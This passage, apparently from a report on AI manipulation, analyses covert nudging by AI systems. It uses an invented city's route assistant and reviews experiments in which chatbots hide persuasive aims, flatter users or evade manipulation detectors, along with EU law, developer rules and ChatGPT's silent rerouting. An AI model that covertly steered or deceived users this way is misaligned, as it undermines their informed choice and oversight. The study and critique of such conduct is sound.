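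Robert Noggle also thinks manipulation can be open. He defines it as pushing someone's beliefs, desires or emotions away from what the manipulator thinks they should be, for example by making her more frightened than the danger warrants. In later work on nudges, he applies a similar test to attention. Making a fact stand out is manipulative if it leads people to give the fact more weight than it deserves, but not if the fact is true and matters to the decision.

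These accounts differ on whether the martini drinker's friends manipulated her. Under Noggle's test, they did not if the calories matter to her decision as much as the articles made them seem to. Under Klenk's, they did if they chose articles only because they expected them to work, rather than to help her see the reasons for staying sober.

The accounts also disagree about which parts of the city's steering are manipulative. The assistant says nothing false, and neither did the monkey keeper in the *Liezi*. But a route's place on a list gives the driver no reason to take it and no information about the junction, so an operator that uses the order simply because it works is manipulating drivers by Klenk's definition. Moving a report of a local crash up the news is different, because the report gives people a reason to be careful. Noggle's test could still count against it, because a resident's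 yearly risk of dying on the road is 1 in 25,000 without the steering, and a crash at the top of the news can make that risk feel much higher.

### When an AI does the nudging

In 2017, the legal scholar Karen Yeung used the word "hypernudge" for a newer kind of influence. A computer system uses data about a person to arrange her options, then rearranges them in response to what she does. It also learns from its other users. Uber did something similar when it told drivers who tried to log off that they were, for example, $10 short of earning $330. The target had no special importance, but the message was personal and well timed.

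Tailoring nudges to each person could help people with unusual needs, who are poorly served by ordinary nudges that treat everyone alike. If the city's assistant learned that the nurse was in trouble for being late, it could stop sending her on the longer route. From the same data, it could also learn that she never scrolls down when she is tired, and wait for those evenings to make the suggestions she would like least.

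Continual adjustment makes it harder for people to learn from experience. Drivers may learn to ignore a fake pothole, but an assistant can replace a trick that has stopped working. Smith and colleagues similarly note that chatbots can change their arguments in response to what users reveal. In a small study they ran while designing their warning tool, one volunteer felt pushed by the chatbot but couldn't tell how until labels made it clearer.

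Many small influences can also add up to a large one that nobody notices. Suppose a resident chooses from 20 lists a day, and the assistant makes her 2 percentage points more likely to pick the option it steers her toward. That changes about 146 of her choices a year (20 × 365 × 0.02). If she would otherwise pick a certain kind of option half the time, she would need to record about 2,500 choices before a shift from 50% to 52% stood out clearly from chance. For a choice she makes once a day, that would take nearly seven years.

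The operator could see the effect in a day by steering half of the city's million residents and leaving the other half alone. The steered half would pick the favoured option about 10,000 more times, while chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 500. The operator can therefore measure how well its steering works even when the people it steers cannot tell it is happening.

Outsiders may also find no common pattern. A journalist who investigated the assistant would see only the lists it made for her. The register that Ivanković and Engelen propose also depends on nudges looking much the same from place to place, and a million changing lists would not. The operator could instead register its aims and the total effects, and let inspectors check its records. It could also give the same list to everyone who makes the same request at the same time. Neighbours could then compare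 lists, though the nurse would lose the benefit of an assistant that knew about her job.

Another AI could help people notice when a chatbot is steering them. The volunteers in Smith and colleagues' design study liked short labels next to the messages, but they rarely used a panel that listed every tactic the chatbot had tried, because it showed too much. A useful monitoring AI would therefore have to select what to show, and people would need some reason to trust its selection.

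### Whether unavoidable influence excuses aimed influence

An assistant that suggests routes has to put one of them first, so it can't avoid influencing drivers altogether. But it doesn't have to study each driver to find out which order will sway her. It can instead sort routes by what the driver asked for, such as speed. This still influences drivers, but for a reason they know and share. Because some influence is unavoidable, the assistant can be excused for having an order, but not for choosing one to produce a particular result, and even less for tailoring that order to each driver.

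The operator can reasonably reply that once it knows listing the fastest route first leads to ten more deaths a year, leaving the list alone is also a choice, and those deaths are a foreseen result of it. This gives the operator a reason to act. But it could act openly, by telling drivers about the junction or asking the council to build a roundabout, so the reply doesn't justify secrecy unless the open methods fail.

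An AI might also steer people in ways nobody planned. Chatbots may do this when their training happens to reward flattery. If the city's assistant were trained to reduce deaths, it might learn on its own that residents drive less when the news alarms them. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum think manipulation has to be intentional, so it is unclear whether they would call this manipulation before the operator noticed the effect and decided to keep it. Klenk leaves open whether a machine can itself be the manipulator. Whether anyone intended the effect makes little difference to the residents, who are equally alarmed either way.

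The accounts apply to the three versions of the city as follows:

| Test | Version 1: the operator tells nobody | Version 2: it publishes the policy | Version 3: it marks each steered suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thaler and Sunstein: could the operator defend it publicly? | Yes, if it would be willing to | Yes, if the published reasons are good | Yes, if the published reasons are good |
| Bovens: could an attentive person spot each instance? | No | Probably not | Yes |
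| Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum: is the influence hidden? | Yes, so it is manipulation if the operator means to hide it | Partly, since residents know the aim but not the instance | No |
| Noggle: does it distort beliefs, feelings or attention? | Yes, if drivers think the first route is the fastest or the news exaggerates the danger | Less likely to mislead drivers, but the news may still exaggerate | The news may still exaggerate |
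| Klenk: does the operator care whether its method shows people reasons? | Not if it uses whatever works | Not if it uses whatever works | Only if it means the marker to give the reason |

Version 3 does best, but a marker that says only "steered" would not satisfy Klenk. The assistant could instead write beside the route: "Avoids a dangerous junction. Two minutes longer." The driver would then know what she was giving up and why, and the assistant could still list the safer route first.

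Some drivers would read this and take the fast route. Ivanković and Engelen think it is normally good when openness weakens a nudge because people disagree with it. This is convincing when the driver is risking only her own life, but less so when she saves two minutes by putting a cyclist in danger. If that danger is serious enough to justify overriding her choice, though, the city could close the junction to cars, and she would at least know it had done so.

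## What experiments show about noticing, disclosure and effect

A sentence beside each route telling drivers why it is listed first might lead to deaths if many of them then ignored the recommended route. Researchers have tested whether people notice that someone is steering them, whether telling them weakens the effect, and whether they stand by their choices once they know. Most of these experiments used advertising or political argument, and few steered people for their own good, so they are only indirect evidence about the invented city.

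### Whether people notice

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 American e-book readers chose a book from a catalogue of 5,495. A fifth of the books, picked at random, counted as "sponsored". Some participants used an ordinary search engine that put sponsored books at the top of each page. Others told a chatbot what they wanted to read. For one group, the chatbot put a sponsored book first but described every book neutrally. For another, it tried to persuade people to choose the sponsored book.

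Participants chose a sponsored book 22.4% of the time with the search engine, 26.8% with the neutral chatbot, and 61.2% with the persuasive chatbot. Random choice would have produced 20%. Only 22.3% of the people who used the persuasive chatbot said afterwards that they had noticed any bias. Even if all of them chose sponsored books, about 39% of the group chose one without reporting any bias, roughly twice the rate expected by chance.

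The chatbot's most effective techniques seem to have been those that made unsponsored books look worse, by adding caveats to their descriptions or describing them briefly and flatly. Readers may notice gushing praise, but they would notice an unfairly weak description only if they knew what a fair one looked like.

The city's assistant only changes the order of a list, so the neutral chatbot is the closest comparison. The chatbot's ordering led people to choose sponsored books about 7 percentage points more often than chance, and hardly anyone could say which books it had favoured. Order might matter more for routes, since people usually have stronger tastes in books than in roads.

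Software for detecting manipulation may not catch much more of it than people do. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026), 1,035 people asked a chatbot for everyday advice about matters such as money, work and health. Some of the chatbots had a hidden aim, either harmful or prosocial. The researchers then scored the conversations with existing tools for detecting manipulation and persuasion. Of the nine scores, only one was significantly correlated with how far people's beliefs had moved, and that correlation was weak (0.14).

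AI systems that read the transcripts and predicted the change did better, with correlations of about 0.4. Their predictions matched the real changes least well when the chatbot had a prosocial aim and tailored its advice to the person. For three of the four systems, the size of the errors did not differ significantly between conditions, so the weaker match may be due to chance. If it isn't, personalised steering for good ends could be particularly hard for an outside inspector to measure.

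### Telling people about a nudge

Many researchers have tested Bovens's conjecture that nudges work best when people are unaware of them. Bruns, Fillon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing transparent and covert nudges*, combined 117 results from 23 publications, with 15,855 participants. Each experiment compared a hidden nudge with a similar one that came with a message about it, such as a note explaining a default's purpose.

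Disclosure did not weaken the nudges' effect on behaviour, and on average it seemed to strengthen it slightly, by 0.12 standard deviations. If 50% of people went along with a hidden nudge, an increase of that size would mean about 55% went along with a disclosed one.

The increase may not be real. Some corrections for unpublished results removed it, while another made it larger. A few of the disclosures also asked people to help the researchers, which gave them an extra reason to comply. In the experiments that included a group with no nudge, disclosed and hidden nudges did not differ significantly in effectiveness.

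That extra group matters because disclosure can't weaken a nudge that has no effect. Say the firm offers a pension to 100 employees, 50 of whom would join on their own. If 50 stay in whether the default is hidden or disclosed, disclosure looks harmless only because the default did nothing.

Researchers disagree about how much nudges change behaviour on average. In 2022, Maximilian Maier and colleagues reanalysed a large collection of nudge experiments and found no clear evidence of an average effect after correcting for unpublished failures. That year, Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos reported that nudges in academic papers changed behaviour by 8.7 percentage points on average, compared with 1.4 points in trials by two large American nudge units. Defaults seem to work better than most nudges, although their effects vary widely.

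Bruns and colleagues' figures support Michaelsen's doubts about the methods of disclosure experiments. Defaults account for 88% of the results. Nearly all the experiments took place online or in a laboratory, usually with little at stake. The only two field experiments, both on food choices in the Netherlands, found almost no difference between hidden and disclosed nudges.

Defaults probably survive disclosure because opting out still takes effort. An employee who learns why the firm enrolled her still has to fill in the form to leave. Disclosure is more likely to weaken a nudge that relies on a false belief, such as drivers' assumption that the first route is the fastest.

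### Telling people that their partner is a machine

Some influence depends on what people believe about its source. In the experiment by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues, 698 people played at least 50 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each player earns more in any one round by betraying the other, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both betray. About half played with a person and half with a bot, and the researchers lied to about half of each group about which it was.

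The bot rewarded cooperation, forgave occasional lapses and punished long stretches of betrayal. Overall, people cooperated in 46% of rounds with bots and 41% with humans, but telling people that their partner was a bot reduced cooperation by about ten percentage points. People cooperated more with a bot they thought was human than with a real human. When they knew what their partner was, they cooperated less with bots than with humans, and the gap closed only late in the game, as cooperation between humans declined.

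The prejudice was clear by the second round, and dozens of rounds with a cooperative bot did not remove it. The researchers told another 190 players that people do better if they treat the bot as if it were human, but this made almost no difference. Players who cooperated more tended to earn more, so players' suspicion of the bot probably cost them money.

An operator who preferred not to disclose an AI's involvement could cite this as a case where people do better when they don't know. However, the experiment predates ChatGPT, and more recent ones have found that people can be more receptive to a machine than to a person. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which people discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some thought they were talking to an AI and others to a person, but an AI wrote all the replies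 and always argued against the participant's view. The people who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many assumed that an AI's position was fixed, so they saw little point in trying to change it.

These results are compatible because the same disclosure can weaken one kind of influence and strengthen another. In a prisoner's dilemma, people need to trust their partner to return a favour, and they seem to have trusted bots less. In an argument, the persuader benefits if the other person doesn't argue back.

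A machine's influence may also depend little on what people think of it. Hirokazu Shirado and Nicholas Christakis published an experiment in 2017 in which each member of a network had to choose a colour different from their neighbours'. Groups often got stuck in arrangements that suited most members but left a conflict somewhere. A few bots that occasionally chose at random broke these deadlocks, and with bots at the centre of the network, the typical time to a solution fell by more than half. A random move can break a deadlock whoever makes it, so labelling the bots would probably not weaken their effect much.

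### Telling people that a chatbot wants to persuade them

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, compared telling people what a chatbot is with telling them what it is trying to do. They had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies on behalf of a campaign. One group saw no label, and another saw a prominent label marking the content as AI-generated. A third group saw the same label and the chatbot's instructions, which were to argue for a specified position, persuade with facts, and hide its aim.

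On a 100-point scale, support for the policy rose by 12.6 points with no label, 13.1 with the AI label and 6.3 with the instructions. The AI label probably made no difference because at least 98% of every group, including the group without a label, realised that they were talking to an AI.

People who read the instructions argued back more, found the conversation more manipulative, and wanted tougher penalties for the campaign. It is unclear which part of the instructions caused this. Learning that a chatbot has orders to hide its aim may put people off more than learning the aim itself. An honest assistant would have no such orders to reveal, so disclosure might put people off less.

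Disclosure could also have a different effect in ordinary life than in the experiment. Participants had to stay for at least two exchanges, whereas other people could read the disclosure and close the window. People might also get used to such disclosures and stop reading them. The researchers chose the policies because chatbots had already proved persuasive on them, but disclosure also reduced the chatbot's effect on the half of those policies where people were less persuadable.

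A warning can make a chatbot less persuasive without revealing the chatbot's aim. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) ran two experiments in which 3,208 Americans talked about politics with a chatbot instructed to change their minds. Some first read that such systems can have motives beyond giving accurate information and may emphasise one side of an issue. These warnings reduced the change in people's views by about half, without significantly reducing their trust in AI generally.

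In the second experiment, some people also learned which side the chatbot would take. This more specific warning reduced the change in views by 3.5 points, only slightly more than the 3.2 points for the general warning.

This suggests that general disclosure might make people nearly as wary as case-by-case disclosure does. But the participants read the general warning just before the conversation it applied to. A resident in version 2 of the city may have read the operator's policy months before she asks for a route, and may have forgotten it.

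Labels had much less effect on the e-book readers. Salvi and colleagues told one group in advance that the chatbot would promote some books, and marked each of those books "Sponsored". This is close to version 3, where the assistant marks each steered suggestion. In this group, 55.5% chose a sponsored book, compared with 61.2% of those who had no warning or labels, and the difference was not statistically significant. The labelled group took part a few weeks after the unlabelled one, which makes the comparison a little less reliable.

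### Why the results differ

The experiments disclosed different things and tested different kinds of influence:

| Experiment | What people learned | What happened to the influence |
|---|---|---|
| Bruns and colleagues | That there was a nudge, or what it was for | No weaker on average |
| Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues | That their partner was a bot | Cooperation fell by about 10 percentage points |
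| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | That the chatbot was an AI | 13.1 points, against 12.6 without the label |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | The chatbot's aim, method and order to hide its aim | 6.3 points, against 12.6 |
| Orchinik and Rand | That chatbots can have instructions to persuade | Fell by about half |
| Salvi and colleagues | Which books the chatbot was promoting | 55.5% chose one, against 61.2% |

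Disclosure can't make much difference if people already know what it tells them, as with the AI label. It may also fail if it doesn't tell them how the influence works. The "Sponsored" label identified the books the chatbot was promoting, but much of the chatbot's influence may have come from what it said about the other books. People who saw the labels still did badly when asked which books the chatbot had favoured.

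People also need another basis for deciding. Someone who learns that a chatbot is arguing for one side of a political issue can rely on the opinion she already had. The e-book readers often had no earlier opinion of the books, and the researchers had asked them not to look anything up online, so they could distrust the chatbot and still have no better way to choose.

Disclosure might matter less when an AI influences people mainly by giving them facts, because they still have those facts after learning its aim. *Just the Facts* (2026) tested how conversations with AI reduce belief in conspiracy theories. A chatbot that gave relevant facts and counterarguments, without being told to persuade, reduced belief by 11.6 points on average, about as much as one explicitly told to persuade. A chatbot that had to persuade without evidence did clearly worse.

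But the chatbot in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment also used facts, and disclosure still halved its effect. The topics may explain this. There are usually decent arguments on both sides of a policy, so people who learn they are hearing only one side have good reason to discount it. The evidence about a typical conspiracy theory is much more one-sided. Accident figures for a junction would be just as relevant to drivers who knew why the city's operator was sharing them, but less convincing to drivers who suspected it had picked the worst year.

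### When hiding influence makes it weaker

An AI may have to give up some influence to stay unnoticed. When Salvi and colleagues told the chatbot to hide its intentions, only 14.6% of people noticed any bias, but the share choosing a sponsored book fell from 61.2% to 40.7%. The chatbot tailored its praise to the reader less often and gave the other books fairer descriptions. These changes in technique accounted for more than half of the fall.

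Hidden argument can have very little effect over a longer period. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group spent eight weeks using a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Another used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. The hidden argument changed opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for the single open conversation.

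This doesn't show that secrecy itself made the argument 21 times weaker, because the hidden chatbot had to wait for economic policy to come up, and it rarely does when people are using a chatbot for something like planning dinner. People in the open conversation heard a full argument about it. Outside an experiment, however, they could have declined that conversation. The researchers therefore think that experiments with assigned conversations overstate the danger of AI persuasion.

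The results are easier to reconcile with Salvi and colleagues' given what people were doing in each study. The e-book readers had asked for help with a choice they were about to make, and many probably had no favourite among the books offered. A political opinion may be years old, and people do not usually revise it in the middle of another task. The city's drivers are more like the e-book readers, because they ask the assistant for a route just before they choose one.

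Small effects can still matter when they reach many people. If hidden argument led 1% of the city's residents to switch sides, those 10,000 people could decide a close vote.

### Whether people stand by their choices

After the e-book readers chose a book, Salvi and colleagues offered them a dollar instead of it. They then explained the experiment, revealed which books they had sponsored, and let people choose again. In the groups with a persuasive chatbot, the share keeping the book fell by about 5 percentage points. In the search-engine group it fell by 1.2 points, a drop that could be due to chance.

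Most people who had kept their book still kept it after learning the truth. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbot had created genuine conviction, but the evidence is weak because only about a third of people kept the book in the first place. The average book cost $7.40, so most participants can't have cared much which one they chose. The result also combines people who picked sponsored books with people who didn't. If the whole fall in the share keeping their book came from the 61% who picked a sponsored one, it was about 8 percentage points among them.

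People seem to hold a belief less strongly after learning that an AI misled them about the facts. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss with an AI a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The AI argued for the theory with some participants and against it with others, and it could change beliefs in either direction. When the researchers later corrected what the AI had said for the theory, the increase in belief disappeared.

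This fits with what happened to the e-book readers. Someone who learns that a chatbot was promoting a novel may still want to read it, but someone who believed a theory because of a false claim loses her reason to believe it when she learns that the claim is false. More drivers would probably stand by their choices if the city steered them with true claims about dangerous roads than if it relied on their mistaking the first route for the fastest.

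People's approval before they learn the truth is poor evidence that an AI has treated them well. In Costello and colleagues' experiments, people the AI had argued into a conspiracy theory rated it as more informative and collaborative than people it had argued out of one. They also reported more trust in AI. Steered residents in version 1 could be equally enthusiastic in a survey whether or not the assistant was helping them.

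People may keep a choice and still object to how someone influenced it. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, participants who read the chatbot's instructions still moved 6.3 points towards the campaign's position, but they were more critical of its methods. Similarly, a driver might keep taking the quieter road but want the operator fined for hiding the reason.

### Steering for people's own good

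Experiments with disclosed nudges come closest to testing benevolent steering, because some of the nudges were meant to encourage healthier or more generous choices. In the health experiments that Bruns and colleagues collected, disclosure had no clear effect on behaviour, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a modest negative effect. Across all the nudges, people who knew about them were about as satisfied with their choices as people who did not.

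Shen and colleagues gave some chatbots hidden prosocial aims, such as supporting a lonely person without making them dependent on the chatbot. But the researchers decided which aims were prosocial, and they note that steering can be good for society while being paternalistic towards the person. This problem didn't arise with the bots that broke deadlocks in Shirado and Christakis's experiment, because everyone in the group already wanted to solve the puzzle. The city's drivers don't all agree about trading time for safety.

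Warnings could also make people resist help. Orchinik and Rand tested their warning only against political persuasion and left its effect on prosocial persuasion to future work. Smith and colleagues' disclosures made people resist a chatbot whose aim was harmful. If a disclosure made drivers equally resistant to an alert about a dangerous junction, it would protect their judgement from the operator but leave them less safe on the road.

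A rough estimate of how disclosure would affect the city's road deaths depends on which experiments its steering resembles. If disclosure weakened the steering as little as it weakens defaults, yearly deaths would still fall from 40 to about 30. If it halved the effect, as warnings about political chatbots did, deaths would fall to 35. Reordering routes seems closer to a default, because a tired driver may take the first one even when she knows why it is there. Reordering the news works partly by changing how dangerous people think the roads are, so it is closer to political persuasion.

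The estimate is rough partly because most of these experiments involved a single short session, whereas residents would use the assistant for years. A driver who sees the same explanation beside a route every evening might stop reading it and take the route out of habit. Or she might add up the minutes she has lost and start scrolling down to other routes.

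## What law and AI developers' rules say about hidden influence for good ends

The law may determine whether the city's drivers ever see a reason beside a route. Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans some kinds of manipulation by AI systems, and Article 50 requires companies to tell people certain facts about the AI systems they encounter. Some AI developers also publish rules about how their models may influence users.

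### The ban on harmful manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) has applied since February 2025. It prohibits companies and public bodies from supplying or using an AI system if all of the following are true:

1. The system uses subliminal techniques, which work outside a person's awareness, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
2. These techniques have the aim or the effect of materially distorting how people behave.
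3. They do so by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, so that people decide something they would not otherwise have decided.
4. This causes significant harm to those people or to somebody else, or is reasonably likely to.

*EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* explains these terms with examples. The guidelines are not binding. The Commission leaves authoritative interpretation to the EU's Court of Justice (*Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices*, 2025).

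Version 1 of the city, where the operator tells nobody, probably uses a subliminal, manipulative or deceptive technique. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the original proposal covered only subliminal techniques, and the European Parliament's amendments added the other two kinds. The European Commission counts misdirection, or drawing attention to one thing so that people miss another, as subliminal. Listing the slower route first may qualify. It may also be deceptive, since drivers assume the first route is the fastest. The Commission notes that under EU consumer law, even accurate information can mislead people if its presentation distorts their decision.

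The Act's ban on manipulation covers techniques that people notice but cannot resist, as well as systems that learn to manipulate during training without anyone intending it. The Commission makes an exception for incidental manipulation if the provider has taken proper precautions. So if the city's assistant learned by itself that alarming news keeps drivers at home, the operator could not escape the ban just by showing that nobody had planned it.

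It is less clear that version 1 impairs anyone's decision enough. The Commission says an informed decision requires knowing the options, their risks and benefits, and how the AI system might affect one's behaviour. Residents in version 1 know nothing about how the system might affect theirs. But the impairment must be substantial, and authorities normally judge it by its effect on an average person. An average driver can scroll down, and the operator would argue that a two-minute detour hardly affects her life. Where a system tailors its influence to individuals, authorities may also consider how it affects a particular person. That might help the nurse, who could lose her job over a two-minute delay.

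### Whether good results make it lawful

The harm condition seems to allow most benevolent steering. The Commission assesses harm by its severity, scale, duration and reversibility, among other things, and does not normally count bruises as significant. Residents who lose a few minutes and become slightly less likely to die on the road probably do not suffer significant harm.

One of the European Commission's examples, a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to steer people away from smoking, supports this reading. Quitting may cause some stress and discomfort, but the Commission considers this temporary and outweighed by the health benefit, so the ban does not apply. An AI version of Bovens's television programme, with its hidden pictures of happy carrot-eaters, would presumably fall outside the ban too.

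People who use a therapeutic chatbot have at least asked for therapy, whereas the city's residents asked only for a route. Consent matters elsewhere in the guidelines. The Commission says that a system using subliminal techniques to teach a foreign language is not manipulative if it is open about this and users freely agree. In medical treatment, the Commission expects patients to consent explicitly to such techniques. But it allows the smoking chatbot because the chatbot causes no significant harm, without asking whether the smokers agreed.

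An AI system can still fall under the ban when its provider means well. In another of the Commission's examples, a well-being chatbot meant to keep its users healthy exploits their vulnerabilities, so that some of them exercise without rest or water. The ban applies if a heart attack is a foreseeable result.

Benefits and harms may also fall on different people. Suppose the city's steering prevents 13 deaths a year at the dangerous junction but causes 3 on the longer routes. Deaths fall from 40 to 30, but three people die because drivers made choices they would not otherwise have made, and Article 5(1)(a) covers harm to other people. In the smoking example, the same person suffers the discomfort and gets the benefit, so a court could learn little from the example about whether lives saved at the junction can offset deaths on the longer routes. If they cannot, and the other conditions hold,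 the operator could break the law with a policy that saves ten lives a year overall.

Steering that escapes this ban may still break other laws. The Commission notes that EU consumer law does not require significant harm. A shop can break that law by misleading customers into buying things they would not otherwise have bought, so moving winter tyres up the shopping results could break it even if the tyres are worth having. The EU's Digital Services Act bans misleading interface designs on online platforms and requires platforms to explain the main factors behind their recommendations. This is general disclosure, much like version 2, where the operator publishes its policy. But the requirement applies to platforms such as marketplaces and social networks, and might not cover an assistant that suggests routes.

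### What Article 50 requires people to be told

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. Shortly before then, an amending regulation called the Digital Omnibus postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems until December 2027. The Omnibus did not change the substance of the transparency duties, according to *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Goodwin. According to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, the Omnibus also added two prohibitions to the Act.

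The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* sets out what companies have to do:

- Providers of chatbots and similar systems must make sure people know from the start that they are interacting with an AI, unless this is obvious.
- Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output so that software can detect where it came from. Those with systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply.
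- Organisations that use AI to recognise emotions, or to sort people by biometric data, must tell the people exposed to it that the system is operating.
- Organisations must label deepfakes, as well as AI-generated text about matters of public interest that no human has reviewed.

Companies that break these rules risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide turnover.

The operator in version 1 could comply with the first duty by writing "You are talking to an AI" at the top of the screen. Residents would then know that their suggestions came from an AI, but not that the routes had been reordered, who wanted this, or why. If the system only ranked routes in the background, without any two-way exchange with residents, the operator would not have to display the notice.

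The duty to disclose emotion recognition does not go much further. If the assistant detects anxiety in a driver's voice and chooses that moment to suggest the night bus, the operator has to tell her that it is using emotion recognition. According to the European Commission, the operator does not have to tell her the purpose.

Earlier experiments showed that telling people they are talking to an AI may not reduce its influence on them. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest borrowing from the EU's rules on political advertising. Those rules, which do not cover chatbots, require advertisers to name the sponsor of a political advertisement and, if they used personal data to target it, to explain the main criteria and logic of the targeting. A similar rule for the city would require the assistant to name its operator and tell drivers that it ranks routes partly by safety. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr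 also say these disclosures should be binding and open to audit, since a company could misstate its purpose.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a constitution in January 2026 that describes how it wants Claude to behave. *Claude's new constitution* says that publishing the document lets people see which of Claude's behaviours Anthropic intended, make informed choices and give feedback. This reasoning resembles the philosophers' case for publicity. Anthropic expects this transparency to matter more as AI systems gain influence in society.

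However, people who know an AI's principles cannot always predict its behaviour. In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic generally prefers good values and judgement to strict rules, and accepts that this makes Claude somewhat less predictable and transparent. A resident who had read every page might know what Claude was supposed to care about and still be unable to predict how it would order tonight's routes.

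The constitution includes a test for manipulation: if Claude is influencing someone in a way it would not be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong. Like Thaler and Sunstein's publicity principle, this test is hypothetical. An assistant in version 1 would fail if it kept quiet because it expected drivers to object, but might pass if it sincerely expected them to be grateful. The result is less clear if the assistant would be comfortable telling residents everything but keeps quiet because it thinks more of them would die if they knew.

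Version 1 does worse under the constitution's rule that Claude should not create false impressions, even through true statements or selective emphasis. The assistant benefits from drivers' belief that the first route is the fastest. Version 2 may still break this rule with residents who have not read the policy. Version 3 easily passes the disclosure test because the assistant already discloses its influence.

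The disclosure test's weakness is that the AI applies it to itself. An assistant that misjudges what residents would accept will also misjudge what it should be comfortable telling them.

OpenAI's rules for its own models, the Model Spec, put more weight on whose aim the influence serves. The 2025 versions forbade the assistant to pursue an agenda of its own by manipulating users, concealing relevant facts or emphasizing facts selectively. This clearly covers a model that decides for itself to reduce road deaths. It applies less clearly in the city, where the agenda is the operator's. The more relevant rule there is OpenAI's default against misleading users by withholding information that would materially change their understanding. The nurse would understand her journey differently if she knew why her route came first.

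Both companies' rules forbid manipulation whether or not it causes significant harm, so in this respect they are stricter than the European ban. A model that tricked a smoker into quitting could comply with Article 5(1)(a) and still break the companies' rules. But a company can rewrite its own rules, and a user who thinks a model has broken them cannot appeal to a regulator on that ground alone.

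Models can also steer users openly for the users' own good. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) says the company has made its aim of supporting users' real-world relationships more explicit in the Model Spec. Its sample reply to a user who prefers talking to AI over talking to people thanks the user, but says the model is there to add to what people offer, not to replace them. The user can see where the reply is meant to lead the conversation and can argue against it.

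Rules about what a model writes may not cover the software around it, though, including the software that decides which model answers.

### ChatGPT's safety routing

In 2025, many ChatGPT users were strongly attached to the model GPT-4o. According to The Decoder, an update that spring had made it so flattering that it sometimes affirmed destructive emotions, and OpenAI withdrew the update. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5, some users found it cold. heise's *ChatGPT changes model for sensitive topics* reports that some spoke of losing a boyfriend or girlfriend, and that OpenAI then let people keep using GPT-4o. OpenAI also faced lawsuits in the United States claiming that ChatGPT had helped a teenager kill himself.

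In September 2025, OpenAI announced in a blog post that it would send conversations showing "acute distress" to a different model. Later that month, users noticed that ChatGPT was switching models mid-conversation without telling them. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, then explained that OpenAI was testing a safety routing system. He said that when a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics", the system might switch to a model that would handle them with extra care (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). He added that the system assessed each message separately and that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked.

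The rerouting went beyond what the September announcement described. According to The Decoder, one user's technical review found that the system often rerouted harmless emotional or personal messages. Questions about the model's own persona or awareness also triggered rerouting.

Paying subscribers were angry at getting a different model from the one they had chosen. Nield's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* quotes one who complained of "silent overrides" and said that adults deserved to choose for themselves. Users could not turn the routing off. Nield compares this to watching television with the parental controls locked on when there are no children in the house.

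By October, OpenAI had a help page explaining that users would sometimes see "Used GPT-5" under a reply, because ChatGPT sends some sensitive conversations to models that handle them with extra care. In a forum thread started by Diana (2025), *Behavior regression in GPT-4o narrative and psychological depth (Oct 2025)*, one user complained that the mobile app did not show the note and that on a computer it appeared only when you hovered over a tiny icon. Another quoted the page's warning that a model may be wrong about which model it is, and that users should rely on the note. Asking ChatGPT which model had replied, as Turley had suggested, was therefore unreliable.

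On 27 October, OpenAI confirmed that it had rerouted sensitive conversations to safer models. It also estimated that, of every million people who used ChatGPT in a week, about 1,500 had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and about 700 showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Clinicians who compared answers to difficult conversations found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable answers from the new GPT-5 model than from GPT-4o.

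These figures are a good reason to send a suicidal person's message to the better model. They do not show that OpenAI had to do it silently, because they compare models, not routing with and without a notice. A notice could do harm if someone in distress felt that the system had labelled her a problem. But she might also be hurt to discover later that the sympathetic model she had been confiding in had been replaced halfway through the conversation.

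The blog post gave general disclosure, but only of routing for acute distress, so someone who had read it and was writing a sad short story had no reason to expect a switch. Turley's statement covered the wider practice, and the note under each reply gave case-by-case disclosure, at least to users who could see it. Letting people ask falls somewhere between general and case-by-case disclosure. If the answers were reliable, it would meet Bovens's requirement that a watchful person can detect each instance, but it doesn't help someone who never thinks to ask.

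The routing was more intrusive than the city's steering in one respect. A driver who dislikes the first route can choose another, but a ChatGPT user who had chosen GPT-4o could not keep it for a message that the system flagged as sensitive. Rerouting messages without telling users also made OpenAI's motives harder to believe. Some people in the forum thread were sure that the company was doing it to save money and using safety as an excuse. They may have been wrong, but a user whose harmless message was rerouted without explanation had little evidence either way.

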